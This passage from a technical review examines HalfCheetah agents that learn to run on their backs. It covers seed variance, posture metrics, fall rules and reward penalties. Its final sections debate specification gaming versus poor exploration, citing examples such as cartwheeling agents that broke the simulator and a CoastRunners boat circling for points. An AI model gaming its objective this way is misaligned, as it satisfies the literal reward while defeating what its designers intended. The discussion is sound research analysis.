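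Islam and colleagues reported that between 500 and 5,000 training iterations, DDPG's average return on HalfCheetah rose from 2,707 to 3,725, and the standard deviation of its returns fell from 907 to 513. Slow agents catching up would produce this pattern, whether they had been running on their backs or on their feet.

They describe HalfCheetah's dynamics as more stable than Hopper's, with less variation in how agents fail. This may be partly because a fall ends the episode only in Hopper.

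### The Swimmer that did not swim

Henderson and colleagues found agents with a good learning curve but a bad gait, though on Swimmer rather than HalfCheetah. In Swimmer, a jointed body moves through a water-like fluid, and an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming properly. The learning curve rises as the agent gets better at flailing, so training looks successful. They discovered the problem by watching videos, and advise others to show the learned behaviour as well as the returns.

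The paper describes a similar trap on Hopper, where DDPG agents collected the bonus for staying up until the time limit instead of learning to hop forward. Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions flipped HalfCheetah agents. The supplement includes learning curves, settings and significance tests for HalfCheetah, but doesn't describe how the agents moved.

HalfCheetah could have the same problem as Swimmer, since the learning curve also rises as a flipped agent gets better at wriggling. But the Swimmer finding isn't evidence that flipped gaits caused the spread among the ten TRPO runs.

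### An invented mixture of gaits

Suppose that 70 percent of training runs end in an upright gait with a return of 5,000, and 30 percent end in a flipped gait with a return of 1,500. These numbers are invented, and real returns would also vary within each gait. The mean is

0.7 × 5,000 + 0.3 × 1,500 = 3,950

The mean is 3,950, but no run scores close to it. Every agent is either fast and upright or slow and upside down, so a reader who sees only the mean might wrongly imagine a moderately fast cheetah. The standard deviation is 3,500 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 1,604.

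A researcher who trains five agents could get any of these results:

| Flipped runs out of five | Probability | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 5,000 |
| 1 | 36% | 4,300 |
| 2 | 31% | 3,600 |
| 3 | 13% | 2,900 |
| 4 | 3% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1,500 |

About one researcher in six would see no flipped runs and conclude that the algorithm reliably scores 5,000. Another 16 percent would see at least three and might conclude that it usually fails.

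Publishing only the best runs would hide the problem almost completely. Henderson and colleagues list the number of trials in seven earlier papers. Most used three to nine, but two papers reported only their top runs, and one of those reported only the top two or three. If researchers trained five agents from the invented mixture and reported the best two, both would be upright 97 percent of the time.

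Two groups of five agents drawn from the mixture would differ in average return by more than 1,050 points about 30 percent of the time, which is the kind of difference that made the ten TRPO runs famous. Two groups drawn from a single bell curve with the same standard deviation, in which every agent used the same gait at a different speed, would differ by that much about as often. Comparing group averages therefore can't distinguish a mixture of gaits from ordinary variation in speed. A plot of the individual returns might, if they formed two clusters, but someone would still have to check which gait each cluster used.

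### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds affects both false positives (finding a significant difference between equally good algorithms) and false negatives (missing a real difference). They warn that the t-test and the bootstrap can both have inaccurate error rates when the data violate their assumptions. The t-test assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and a mixture of two gaits violates this assumption, which is a problem especially with few seeds.

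A standard approximation for the t-test shows the scale of the problem. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 percent significance level, each algorithm needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the invented mixture's σ of 1,604, detecting a difference of 1,000 points takes about 40 seeds per algorithm. Detecting 500 points takes about 160.

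The appendix of *GEP-PG* describes a more thorough version of the splitting experiment. The researchers trained DDPG 40 times on HalfCheetah and 40 times on a continuous version of Mountain Car, then compared random groups of 20 runs 1,000 times. They concluded that 20 seeds are enough to avoid the misleading differences that groups of five can produce. On Mountain Car, for example, no comparison was significant under the t-test, and at most 5.1 percent were significant under the bootstrap.

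This experiment addresses false positives but not false negatives. With 20 seeds per group and the invented standard deviation, a true difference would need to be about 1,400 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

Researchers who want to study the gait itself need to count flipped agents. If 30 percent of runs flip, nine seeds are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, but if only 10 percent flip, it takes 29. Estimating the share precisely takes more seeds, because six flipped agents out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that a new method reduces the share from 30 to 10 percent, a study would need about 60 seeds per method.

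### A hundred seeds of random search

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) is the largest seed study covered here. Its method, augmented random search (ARS), takes little enough computation to run on 100 seeds per task. The policy is a matrix M, not a neural network. M multiplies the observation to give the motor commands, so HalfCheetah's 17 observations and six commands require only 102 weights.

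At each update, ARS draws N random matrices δ₁ to δ_N and tests each one in both directions, for one episode with M + νδₖ and another with M − νδₖ, where ν sets the size of the change. It then moves M towards the changes that scored better:

M ← M + α / (N σ_R) × Σₖ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ

Here rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻ are the returns of the two episodes, σ_R is the standard deviation of all 2N returns, and α sets the step size. The version tested on HalfCheetah also rescales each observation by its running mean and standard deviation.

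The researchers chose the settings using three seeds, then trained ARS with 100 new seeds on each of six tasks. The seed mattered least on HalfCheetah. ARS succeeded on at least about 70 percent of seeds for every task except Walker2D, where it succeeded on only 20 percent.

ARS's lack of sensitivity to the seed is evidence that HalfCheetah alone does not cause the variation in other studies. The reward and episode rules permit a flipped gait whichever algorithm trains the agent. If they were enough to divide runs into good and bad gaits, ARS should have been sensitive to the seed too.

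Several features of ARS could explain its consistency. All its runs start from the same policy, with every weight at zero, so the unperturbed starting policy sends no motor commands and can't throw the cheetah onto its back. ARS keeps each change in the weights for a whole episode, as parameter noise does. It also compares total returns without discounting, which removes the advantage that discounting gives a quick lunge over a slower start. The study did not test which of these features matters.

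The lack of a survival bonus may also help. Mania and colleagues found that ARS learned to stand still for 1,000 steps on tasks with such a bonus, so they removed the bonus during training. HalfCheetah never had one, so its agents aren't rewarded for standing still.

However, similar returns do not prove that the agents ran upright, because all 100 could have learned the same flipped gait. The researchers describe unusual gaits only for Humanoid, which hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion on some of the slower seeds. With three seeds, ARS reached an average maximum of 5,024 on HalfCheetah after ten million steps, compared with about 11,500 for SAC in earlier work.

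### Whether the variance is avoidable

Bjorck and colleagues picked the five DeepMind Control tasks with the highest variance relative to score. The cheetah task was not among them, which fits Mania and colleagues' finding that HalfCheetah is not unusually sensitive to the seed.

On the walking task, the early failures caused most of the variance. Over 40 seeds, the average score was 769 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. After the researchers combined several fixes, the average rose to 964 and the standard deviation fell to 6. As a rough reconstruction, the original average and standard deviation could come from two very different groups of runs, with about 24 percent scoring around 140 and the rest scoring 964.

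The researchers ruled out other explanations besides the starting weights and first random experience. Replacing a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones reduced its score gradually, so the task did not require perfect control. Starting with a network that could already interpret the images did not remove the variance.

These failures came from a numerical problem that left motor commands stuck at their limits. The agent still tried different actions, because it added exploration noise after the function that limits the commands, but it could barely learn from them. Irpan gives almost the opposite explanation for the flipped gait, in which the agent learns successfully from its experience but stops exploring alternatives.

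Numerical fixes might therefore do little for a flipped agent that is still getting better at wriggling on its back. The combined fixes lowered the scores of the suite's cheetah agents. A higher learning rate improved their performance, so the fixes may have needed different settings. After the fixes, four of the five tasks with the most remaining variance had sparse rewards, where the agent earns nothing until it reaches its goal. HalfCheetah does not have that problem because it rewards all forward movement.

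Much of the variance between seeds was avoidable for one kind of agent on these tasks. No one has tested whether the same is true of the flipped gait.

### Seed counts and reporting in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still use few seeds. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* averages three independent runs per task. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, computes its HalfCheetah scores for SAC from three seeds. If 30 percent of runs flipped, three seeds would include no flipped run about a third of the time.

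*RLDISCOVER* also gives a real example of the mixture problem. On a version of Mountain Car, a run either reached the goal, with a score of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. In a first test of one evolved algorithm, two of three seeds failed and the average was −178.6. With ten seeds, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. If the true success rate is 80 percent, at least two of three runs should fail about one time in ten.

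The researchers could spot the two outcomes because every failure had the same score. A flipped cheetah has no fixed score, and a fast one could score the same as a slow upright runner, so the two outcomes would be harder to tell apart on HalfCheetah.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the benefit of extra seeds. Its creators trained agents with 20 seeds on eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. The 95 percent interval averaged about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. They conclude that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results.

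That may be reasonable advice for estimating an average, but it is less suited to finding a rare gait. If one run in ten flipped, five seeds would miss the flipped gait 59 percent of the time. The interval would then reflect only the variation among upright agents and could be misleadingly narrow. *CRAX* itself warns that a small number of seeds can understate the variance.

Seed effects on HalfCheetah can also depend on the data. *LRT-Diffusion* (2025) trained policies on recorded HalfCheetah movements, with no practice in the simulator. It compared a new way of guiding the policy's actions, with and without a critic, against guidance by the critic alone.

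| Recorded data | New method alone | New method with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | −19.9% (1.1) | +1.5% (1.1) |
| Medium-replay | −6.7% (22.1) | +2.9% (14.7) |

The table gives the average difference from the critic alone, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. On the medium-replay data, which method looked better could depend on the seed. These data come from an agent's replay buffer during training, while the medium data come from a single partly trained policy. The buffer's more varied movement might explain the larger spread, but the researchers did not test this or report gaits.

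More careful statistics may not reveal a second gait. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 for comparing algorithms. This mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so a few extreme results have less influence. The next table applies it to many runs with the invented returns of 5,000 and 1,500.

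| Share of runs that flip | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,650 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 4,300 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 3,950 | 4,650 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 3,600 | 3,950 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 2,900 | 2,550 | 1,500 |

When a quarter of the runs or fewer flip, the interquartile mean is the same as if none did. That makes it useful for judging an algorithm's typical performance but not for measuring how often it fails. The median can fail to show even more flipped runs, up to almost half.

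Researchers who keep their seeds can rerun and examine unusual runs later, provided the software is fully repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, was repeatable on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint. When the seeds differed, the standard deviation of the final returns across five runs was 7 percent of the mean. With similar software for HalfCheetah, a researcher who found a suspiciously low score could repeat that exact run and watch the agent learn to flip.

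For *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues ran 21 trained HalfCheetah agents for 50 episodes per test. They analysed all 17 observations, including those for the torso, to detect disturbances such as stronger gravity or noisy motors. They did not publish the agents' individual returns or gaits, but the pitch readings they recorded would show which agents ran on their backs.

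## How the flipped gait is detected and prevented

Anyone with a HalfCheetah's pitch readings can check whether it runs on its back. Preventing the gait is harder. Researchers have penalized tilting, ended episodes after a flip and handed control to a second policy when the body starts to tip, but they have seldom measured how much each change reduces flipping.

### Why the return is not enough

An agent with a return of 1,700 averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 metres per second, which it could do on its feet or on its back. A very high return is better evidence of an upright gait. Yasui and colleagues measured a mean return of 9,668 over five episodes, with a standard deviation of 90. This was close to the roughly 10,000 reported in the original TD3 paper, and they took it as confirmation that their agent ran stably. The inference is reasonable because agents with action noise, which typically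 flipped, scored only around 1,500 in OpenAI's blog post, but it assumes that no flipped gait can reach 10 metres per second.

### Measuring posture

The most direct measure is the share of steps that the body spends upside down:

F = (number of steps with cos θ < 0) / (total number of steps)

Here θ is the pitch, which LaMOuR's *MuJoCo HalfCheetah Environment Documentation* lists as the second of the 17 observed numbers. The software doesn't wrap the angle, but this doesn't matter because the cosine is the same after a full somersault.

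In the invented example below, four agents have the same return over a 1,000-step episode.

| Agent | Return | Share of steps upside down (F) | Times cos θ changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs slowly on its feet | 1,700 | 0% | 0 |
| Flips at step 30, then wriggles | 1,700 | 97% | 1 |
| Runs, falls at step 500, then wriggles | 1,700 | 50% | 1 |
| Somersaults every two seconds | 1,700 | 50% | 50 |

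The last two agents have the same F, but counting sign changes distinguishes them. Averaging F over many episodes can hide a similar difference, because an agent that flips in half of its episodes and one that spends half of every episode on its back both average 50 percent. It is better to report F for each episode.

With the cut-off of zero, a body counts as flipped once it has tipped past 90 degrees. The 120-degree limit in *When to Ask for Help* corresponds to cos θ < −0.5. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* uses a limit of 2.7 radians (155 degrees, or a cosine of about −0.90) for the ant, a four-legged body that moves in three dimensions. A HalfCheetah lying still on its back would exceed all three limits, since its protruding head tilts the torso by only a little over 10 degrees. While wriggling, it might rock across the strictest limit.

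For the ant, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the equivalent of cos θ, which is the vertical component of an arrow pointing out of the torso's back. It counts the ant as flipped if this component is negative or the torso is less than 0.2 above the ground. Applied to HalfCheetah, the height test could wrongly count a crawling agent as flipped.

Low foot contact is useful supporting evidence that an agent has flipped, but doesn't prove it alone. A cheetah on its back probably touches the ground with its feet less often than an upright one, and Batra and colleagues' humanoid had almost no foot contact when it slid along on its hips. But a fast upright runner can also leave the ground between strides.

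*Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* labels posture separately from speed at each step. Each step's speed label is the most common one among the surrounding steps, so a brief fluctuation doesn't change it. The same smoothing would suit a posture label, since a running body pitches with every stride. The dataset's three target angles are −0.2, 0 and 0.2 radians, all within 12 degrees of level, so they distinguish styles of upright running and do not include a flipped gait.

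Henderson and colleagues recommend showing the learned behaviour because video can reveal movements that these numbers don't capture. Watching every episode of every seed takes a long time, so a researcher could compute F for all of them and watch only the episodes with unusual values, plus a few ordinary ones as a check.

### Penalizing tilt

One way to discourage flipping is to subtract a penalty when the torso tilts. Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, did this for a planning controller. At each step, the controller simulates ten randomly varied sequences of 14 actions, combines them with more weight on the better ones, applies the first action and plans again. The researchers found that the cheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed increased, so they gave more weight to its inclination. Their table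 gives the reward as

r = ṡ − 0.01‖a‖² − inclination

where ṡ is the forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands. They also ended the run if the inclination went beyond 90 degrees in either direction. If the inclination can be negative, the printed formula would reward tilting one way, so they presumably meant its absolute value.

With the angle in radians, the penalty would cost a cheetah on its back about 3.1 reward per step. A flipped gait at 2 metres per second would earn less than standing still, but one at 5 metres per second would earn about 1.9 per step. The penalty alone would therefore not rule out a fast flipped gait, whereas the 90-degree limit does.

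Guzman and colleagues also tried the unmodified reward and found that the controller performed poorly with all three methods they used to tune its settings. They suggest that this reward gave it too little information. They did not count flips or test the penalty and the limit separately, so it isn't clear how much each helped.

Irpan's explanation, in which early falls become habits, can't account for a planner's tendency to flip, because a planner chooses its actions using a model of the body instead of a learned policy. The planner looks only 14 steps ahead, or 0.7 seconds at the standard step length, so it could choose a burst of speed that leaves the cheetah on its back because most of the harm would come after those 14 steps.

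In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), one language model chose what kind of behaviour to try next, another wrote a short reward program for it, and PPO trained a new policy on that program. Reward programs for the cheetah could use its speed, torso height and torso angle. Training did not use the task's original reward.

One program, called "Commando Crawl", rewarded the cheetah for moving forward quickly with its torso close to the ground. It steeply penalized raising the torso and had a separate orientation penalty, which the researchers say suppressed tumbling and flipping. The cheetah learned to drag itself along on its belly. The height penalty alone might not have prevented flipping, because a cheetah on its back also has a low torso. But the researchers don't describe a version without the orientation penalty, so it's unclear how many flips it prevented.

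Another program, "Trampoline Jumper", rewarded high jumps on the spot and penalized tilt and the speed of rotation. Penalizing rotation can discourage a flip as soon as the body starts to turn, when the tilt is still small. But in a running task, it would also penalize the normal pitching of the torso.

A tilt penalty needs to allow for full turns. A cheetah that somersaults and lands on its feet has a pitch reading of about 6.28 radians, so a penalty proportional to that reading would keep penalizing it even though it is upright. A penalty proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the pitch, avoids this because it is zero whenever the body is level and upright, and largest when the body is upside down.

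### Ending the episode after a flip

According to Gymnasium's documentation, users can change HalfCheetah's body model, the weights of the two reward terms, the randomness of the starting state, and whether the observation includes the horizontal position. None of these settings concerns posture, but several researchers have written their own rules for handling falls.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a version called "Cheetah-no-flip", which ends the episode when the head touches the ground. This catches the flipped gait because the head sticks out above the torso and would hit the ground first when the body turns over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) instead sets limits on the height of one part of the body. The table compares these rules with others for HalfCheetah.

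| Source | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman and colleagues | Inclination beyond 90° either way | Run ends |
| Thomas and colleagues | Head touches the ground | Episode ends, with a penalty |
| *SafeExplorer* | Height reading outside −0.5 to 0.5, or pitch above 90° | Episode ends, with a penalty of 1 |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* | Height of one body part outside 0.4 to 1 | Counts as a fall; the episode ends when the safety system intervenes |
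| *When to Ask for Help* | Orientation beyond 120° | Agent can request a reset |

As printed, the pitch limit in *SafeExplorer* covers only one direction. In the usual convention, tipping over backward gives a negative pitch, which would never exceed 90 degrees. The software may use the absolute value, and the height limit might catch some backward flips, but a rule based on cos θ would cover both directions.

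These rules can also end episodes in which the cheetah hasn't flipped. Some of the forward-leaning agents that Packer and colleagues trained fell on their faces and recovered. A head-contact rule would have stopped them before they could get up, and it might also stop the head-down runners that Sun and colleagues described.

*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* ends the ant's episode only after the ant has been upside down for one second, so that it can recover from a fall. The paper has no such rule for HalfCheetah. One second is 20 HalfCheetah steps, which might be too short for an agent still learning to get up.

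### How large the penalty must be

Ending the episode when an agent falls doesn't always discourage falling. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, describes early termination as a way to shape the reward, because a character that falls earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Early termination doesn't deter a HalfCheetah that is losing reward through useless effort, because falling would stop the losses.

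Thomas and colleagues calculated a penalty large enough to prevent this. They treat a failure as a permanent state with a reward of −C at every later step. Suppose that all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that once a fall has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. At best, an agent that is going to fall earns r_max for H steps and −C afterwards. At worst, an agent that stays safe earns r_min forever. Staying safe is always better if

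C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where γ is the discount factor. If HalfCheetah's rewards range from −1 to 10, γ is 0.99 and H is 10, then C must be greater than about 2.2. Because the penalty continues forever, its discounted total is about 216.

The penalty of 1 in *SafeExplorer* is much smaller and applies only once. An agent that expects to lose 0.2 at every future step faces a discounted loss of about 20, so it would still benefit from falling. That incentive disappears once the agent can earn a positive reward by moving forward.

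The calculation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* applies to an agent that has already found the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training. To reduce falls during training, Thomas and colleagues had the agent practise in ten-step sequences simulated by a learned model of the physics. On four tasks, including Cheetah-no-flip, with five seeds each, their method achieved returns similar to or better than those of several safe learning methods that don't use such a model, with far fewer violations. Larger fixed penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

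*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* warns that if its safety system intervened only at the limits that define a fall, the penalty would have to be so large that it would destabilize learning.

### The incentive merely to survive

Another way to deter falling is to give the agent a bonus for every step it stays upright. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) examines survival bonuses and termination rules, among other design choices for simulated movement. A bonus prevents the agent from gaining by ending a bad episode, but it can also discourage the agent from trying to run.

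If a HalfCheetah task ends after a fall, adding a bonus of 1 per step can make standing still more rewarding than early attempts to run. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still would have a return of 100, while a beginner that runs at 1 metre per second and falls after 30 steps would get about 52. Without the bonus, the same attempt would get about 26, which is more than the 0 for standing still.

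Thomas and colleagues removed the survival bonuses from their Hopper, ant and humanoid tasks so that the task reward would not already include the safety goal. They also tested a version of their baseline with the bonus restored. Unlike a bonus, their penalty for failure doesn't directly reward an agent for standing still, but it can still make an agent cautious if almost every early attempt to run ends in a fall.

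### Intervening before the body turns over

*SafeExplorer* also tries to prevent falls. A separate recovery policy takes control whenever the body moves too far from a normal standing position and tries to bring it back. The region in which the learning agent has control starts out very small and grows during training. The agent learns from reward only on the steps when it was acting itself, because otherwise the update would treat the recovery policy's actions as the agent's own. Separately, it learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

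Across ten HalfCheetah seeds, agents fell an average of 15 times in eight million steps, about 255 times less often than with ordinary PPO. Their final reward averaged 3,855, matching or exceeding PPO's. Fewer than about one in 400 interventions ended in a fall, which suggests that a trained controller can usually stop a tipping cheetah from falling.

However, the recovery policy must first be trained. By the checkpoint that the researchers used, this had taken five million steps and caused 168 falls, far more than the 15 that followed. In a simulator, those falls use only computing time, and a researcher who just wants an upright gait may find a fall rule easier.

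For comparison, the researchers tried an older approach that uses the same recovery policy but subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever that policy takes over. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 reduced the average number of falls from 943 to 738 and increased the average reward from 3,415 to 4,427. The number of falls varied so much between seeds, with standard deviations of 1,582 and 932, that the reduction may be due to chance.

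### Selecting among seeds

Parameter noise can help an agent escape the flipped gait during training. Researchers can also train several agents and discard the ones that flipped. If 30 percent of runs flipped, a batch of five would almost always include at least one upright agent. This leaves the task unchanged but multiplies the computation needed for training, and it doesn't make any run less likely to flip.

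Robotics researchers use a version of this approach. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation on assembly tasks and found that different seeds could produce substantially different behaviours. Some policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed such precise timing that it tended to fail on the real robot.

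The researchers trained several policies, tested each with random noise added to its actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot. They don't give the strength of the correlation or the number of seeds, so it is hard to judge how many extra runs the method needs. Each additional seed meant training another policy from scratch, which took 8 to 24 hours on four graphics processors, depending on the task.

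Selecting HalfCheetah agents only for robustness to noise could favour the flipped gait. A cheetah on its back has little further to fall, so noise might barely affect its movement, but it could knock over a fast upright runner. Checking posture first and testing robustness only among upright agents would avoid this.

Selecting a seed makes sense when the goal is to get one good policy, but a comparison of algorithms should include results from every seed.

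### Comparing scores and keeping unusual gaits

Changing the reward or adding a fall rule creates a different task, so the scores can't be compared directly with published HalfCheetah results. A tilt penalty lowers the score of an upright runner that leans, and ending an episode early removes all the reward the agent could have earned later. *SafeExplorer* reports an average of 3,855 with a fall rule, whereas Yasui and colleagues obtained 9,668 without one. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the rule, because the learning algorithms also differed.

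Researchers can reduce this problem by training policies on the modified task and then testing them on the standard one. Reporting the standard return alongside F would show both how fast the agent moved and whether it stayed upright. Researchers would still need to state clearly that these agents had guidance during training that earlier agents did not.

A strict posture rule can also remove desirable gaits. It would prevent an agent from using a fast somersault or learning to recover from a fall. Removing the humanoid's height limit revealed a way of moving that the limit had excluded. An upside-down gait can even be the goal. *Around the World* describes a 270-gram four-legged robot that can walk either way up.

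In *Around the World* (2026), a single controller made the real robot walk at 0.15 metres per second both upright and upside down, with five trials in each orientation. The typical speed error was 0.037 metres per second upright and 0.050 upside down. A robot like this might land either way up after a fall, so a rule that ended training whenever it turned over would remove a useful ability.

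## Whether the flipped gait is specification gaming or a failure of exploration

The flipped gait could result from a reward that ignores posture, or from exploration that settles on a poor way of moving. The available scores suggest that exploration is the cause, because flipped agents have earned less than agents that escaped the gait. But nobody has measured how fast a HalfCheetah can run on its back, and the lack of a posture term in the reward probably makes the gait easier to fall into.

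### The argument for specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Applied to HalfCheetah, the argument has four steps:

1. The designer wanted the cheetah to run on its feet.
2. The reward depends on speed and effort but not on posture.
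3. The agent earns reward while lying on its back.
4. It therefore satisfies the stated objective without doing what the designer wanted.

The first three have good support. Irpan describes the goal as learning a running gait, and Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also write in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that the cheetah should run. Nathan Lambert adds in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, on Interconnects, that anything a reward leaves out effectively has a weight of zero.

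The fourth step is weaker, because the objective is to go as fast as possible, not merely to move forward. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list that Krakovna maintains, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm earned reward when the bottom face of the red block rose above a certain height, so it flipped the block over, which fully met the height condition. By contrast, a cheetah that wriggles along at 2 metres per second has earned some reward but hasn't gone as fast as possible.

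### The argument for a failure of exploration

Irpan uses "reward hacking" for a clever solution that earns more than the one the designer had in mind. His argument is shorter:

1. Reward hacking earns more than the intended solution.
2. Moving on its back earns the cheetah less than running on its feet.
3. The flipped agent is therefore not hacking the reward. It is stuck at a poor local optimum because it explored too little before repeating what had worked.

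He considers reward hacking the exception and poor local optima much more common. The first step of his argument is his own definition, and the second is a claim about scores, for which he gives no figures. Others use a broader definition. Krakovna and colleagues don't require a higher score. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", without saying how effective it must be.

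Irpan's examples of badly defined rewards don't all fit his definition either. In one secondhand story, an agent learning to navigate a room could end the episode without a penalty by leaving. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. If a skilled navigator could have scored above zero by staying, this agent was also stuck at a local optimum.

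### A test that separates them

One way to settle the question is to compare the best upright gait with the best flipped gait, using the same body and reward. Let J_up be the highest return of any policy that keeps the cheetah on its feet, and J_flip the highest return of any policy that keeps it on its back for nearly the whole episode.

- If J_flip is greater than J_up, the reward is at fault. Even a perfect search would prefer the flipped gait to running.
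- If J_flip is less than J_up, the search is at fault. The reward already favours running, but training has failed to find a good enough run.

If the flipped and upright gaits scored equally, that would also be evidence of a flaw in the reward, since the agent would have no reason to get up. This could happen in the DeepMind Control walking task, where the reward stops increasing at 2 metres per second.

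The test has to compare the best gait of each kind. A well-trained agent on its back could outscore a poorly trained upright one, but that would only show that the upright agent needed more training.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored higher this way than it could have by completing the course normally, so the reward was clearly at fault.

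The two explanations also imply different results from better algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Improvements in training should therefore make the flipped gait more common if it is the best way to earn reward, but rarer if it is a local optimum.

### What the scores show

Plappert and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Their flipped agents scored lower than the agents that escaped the flipped gait. Parameter noise made this gait less common without any change to the reward, as one would expect if poor exploration was the cause.

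However, this experiment compared typical agents, not the best possible ones. The agents that escaped ran at only about 3 metres per second, while Yasui and colleagues' agent reached at least 9.7. If that agent ran on its feet, as its score suggests, a flipped gait would have to be even faster to outperform running upright.

None of the studies covered here reports a flipped gait anywhere near that speed. This is only weak evidence that such a gait is impossible, because most of them don't report posture, and a fast flipped agent could be mistaken for an upright one. Guzman and colleagues found that their planner tended to turn the cheetah over as it sped up, so flips aren't limited to agents that are still learning to run. But this doesn't show that the cheetah could go faster upside down.

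A researcher could estimate J_flip by starting every episode with the cheetah on its back and ending the episode if it rolled upright. Training a strong algorithm such as TD3 on this task, with many seeds, would give a lower bound on J_flip, since an agent can get stuck at a local optimum on its back too. A best score of 4,000 after extensive training would strongly suggest that running upright is better, while a score of 12,000 would overturn Irpan's classification.

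### Cartwheels that broke the simulator

HalfCheetah agents have also found a much clearer exploit. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether automatic tuning of settings such as the learning rate could beat settings chosen by a human expert. Its agents used PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict the physics from experience and plans its actions from those predictions.

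One tuning method was population-based training, which trains many agents at once. At intervals, it replaces the networks and settings of the worst agents with copies from the best, then slightly alters the copied settings. In this study, the worst agents also received the data the best had collected.

Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled continuously instead of running. When population-based tuning adjusted how PETS learned the physics, the top five agents averaged a return of about 50,000. Under the standard reward, that is a mean speed of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour, for a body with a torso one metre long. Some agents moved so fast that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it broke down. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, the resulting warning appeared about 40 seconds into a 50-second episode.

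The cartwheels scored about five times the roughly 10,000 that many agents reached in a related experiment, where the researchers tuned the planner instead. Judged by the same comparison as the flipped gait, the cartwheels are therefore a fault of the task and not of the search. It is less clear how much of the fault lies in the reward and how much in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues describe a bug that lets forward speed increase without limit, so a cartwheeling body might not reach 50 metres per second in a simulator with more accurate physics.

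This result provides little evidence about the flipped gait, because a cartwheeling cheetah is upside down for only part of each turn, while an agent that wriggles on its back stays there. Counting both as "flipped" would reverse the result of the test, so a researcher would need to measure how often the body turns over as well as how long it spends upside down.

The experiment also complicates the idea of a local optimum. One version of population-based training returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. All the agents in that population learned to run fast instead of cartwheeling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rollbacks replaced agents that stumbled or fell before they could learn to cartwheel.

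Compared with the cartwheels, those runners were themselves stuck at a local optimum, earning about a fifth of the available reward, yet they did exactly what the designer wanted. A score far below that of the best possible policy therefore isn't always a sign of a training failure that anyone would want to fix. It is more useful to compare the flipped gait with upright running.

Luck mattered here too. The researchers' best schedules for changing settings did not reliably work as well when reused in new runs.

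### How published collections classify the two gaits

Krakovna has kept the list of specification gaming examples since 2018 and intended it for clear hacks, not for solutions that are merely poor. The copy in *Specification Gaming Examples*, which dates from 2021 or later, has about 60 entries. It includes the cartwheels, under the title "Half Cheetah spinning", but not the flipped gait.

The copy credits Irpan for two other entries, the Lego block and an evolved electronic circuit, so the omission doesn't seem to be due to ignorance of his post. He had classified the flipped cheetah as a local optimum, and leaving it out is consistent with that view. But the omission is only weak evidence that Krakovna considered the case and rejected it, because the list depends partly on what people submit. Later versions of the list may differ.

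The list doesn't always separate specification gaming from failures of exploration. One entry describes a simulated human skeleton with muscles that learned to hop, dive and make "pigeon jumps" to increase its reward. It is unclear from the entry whether ordinary running would have scored higher, so some of these gaits could be local optima too.

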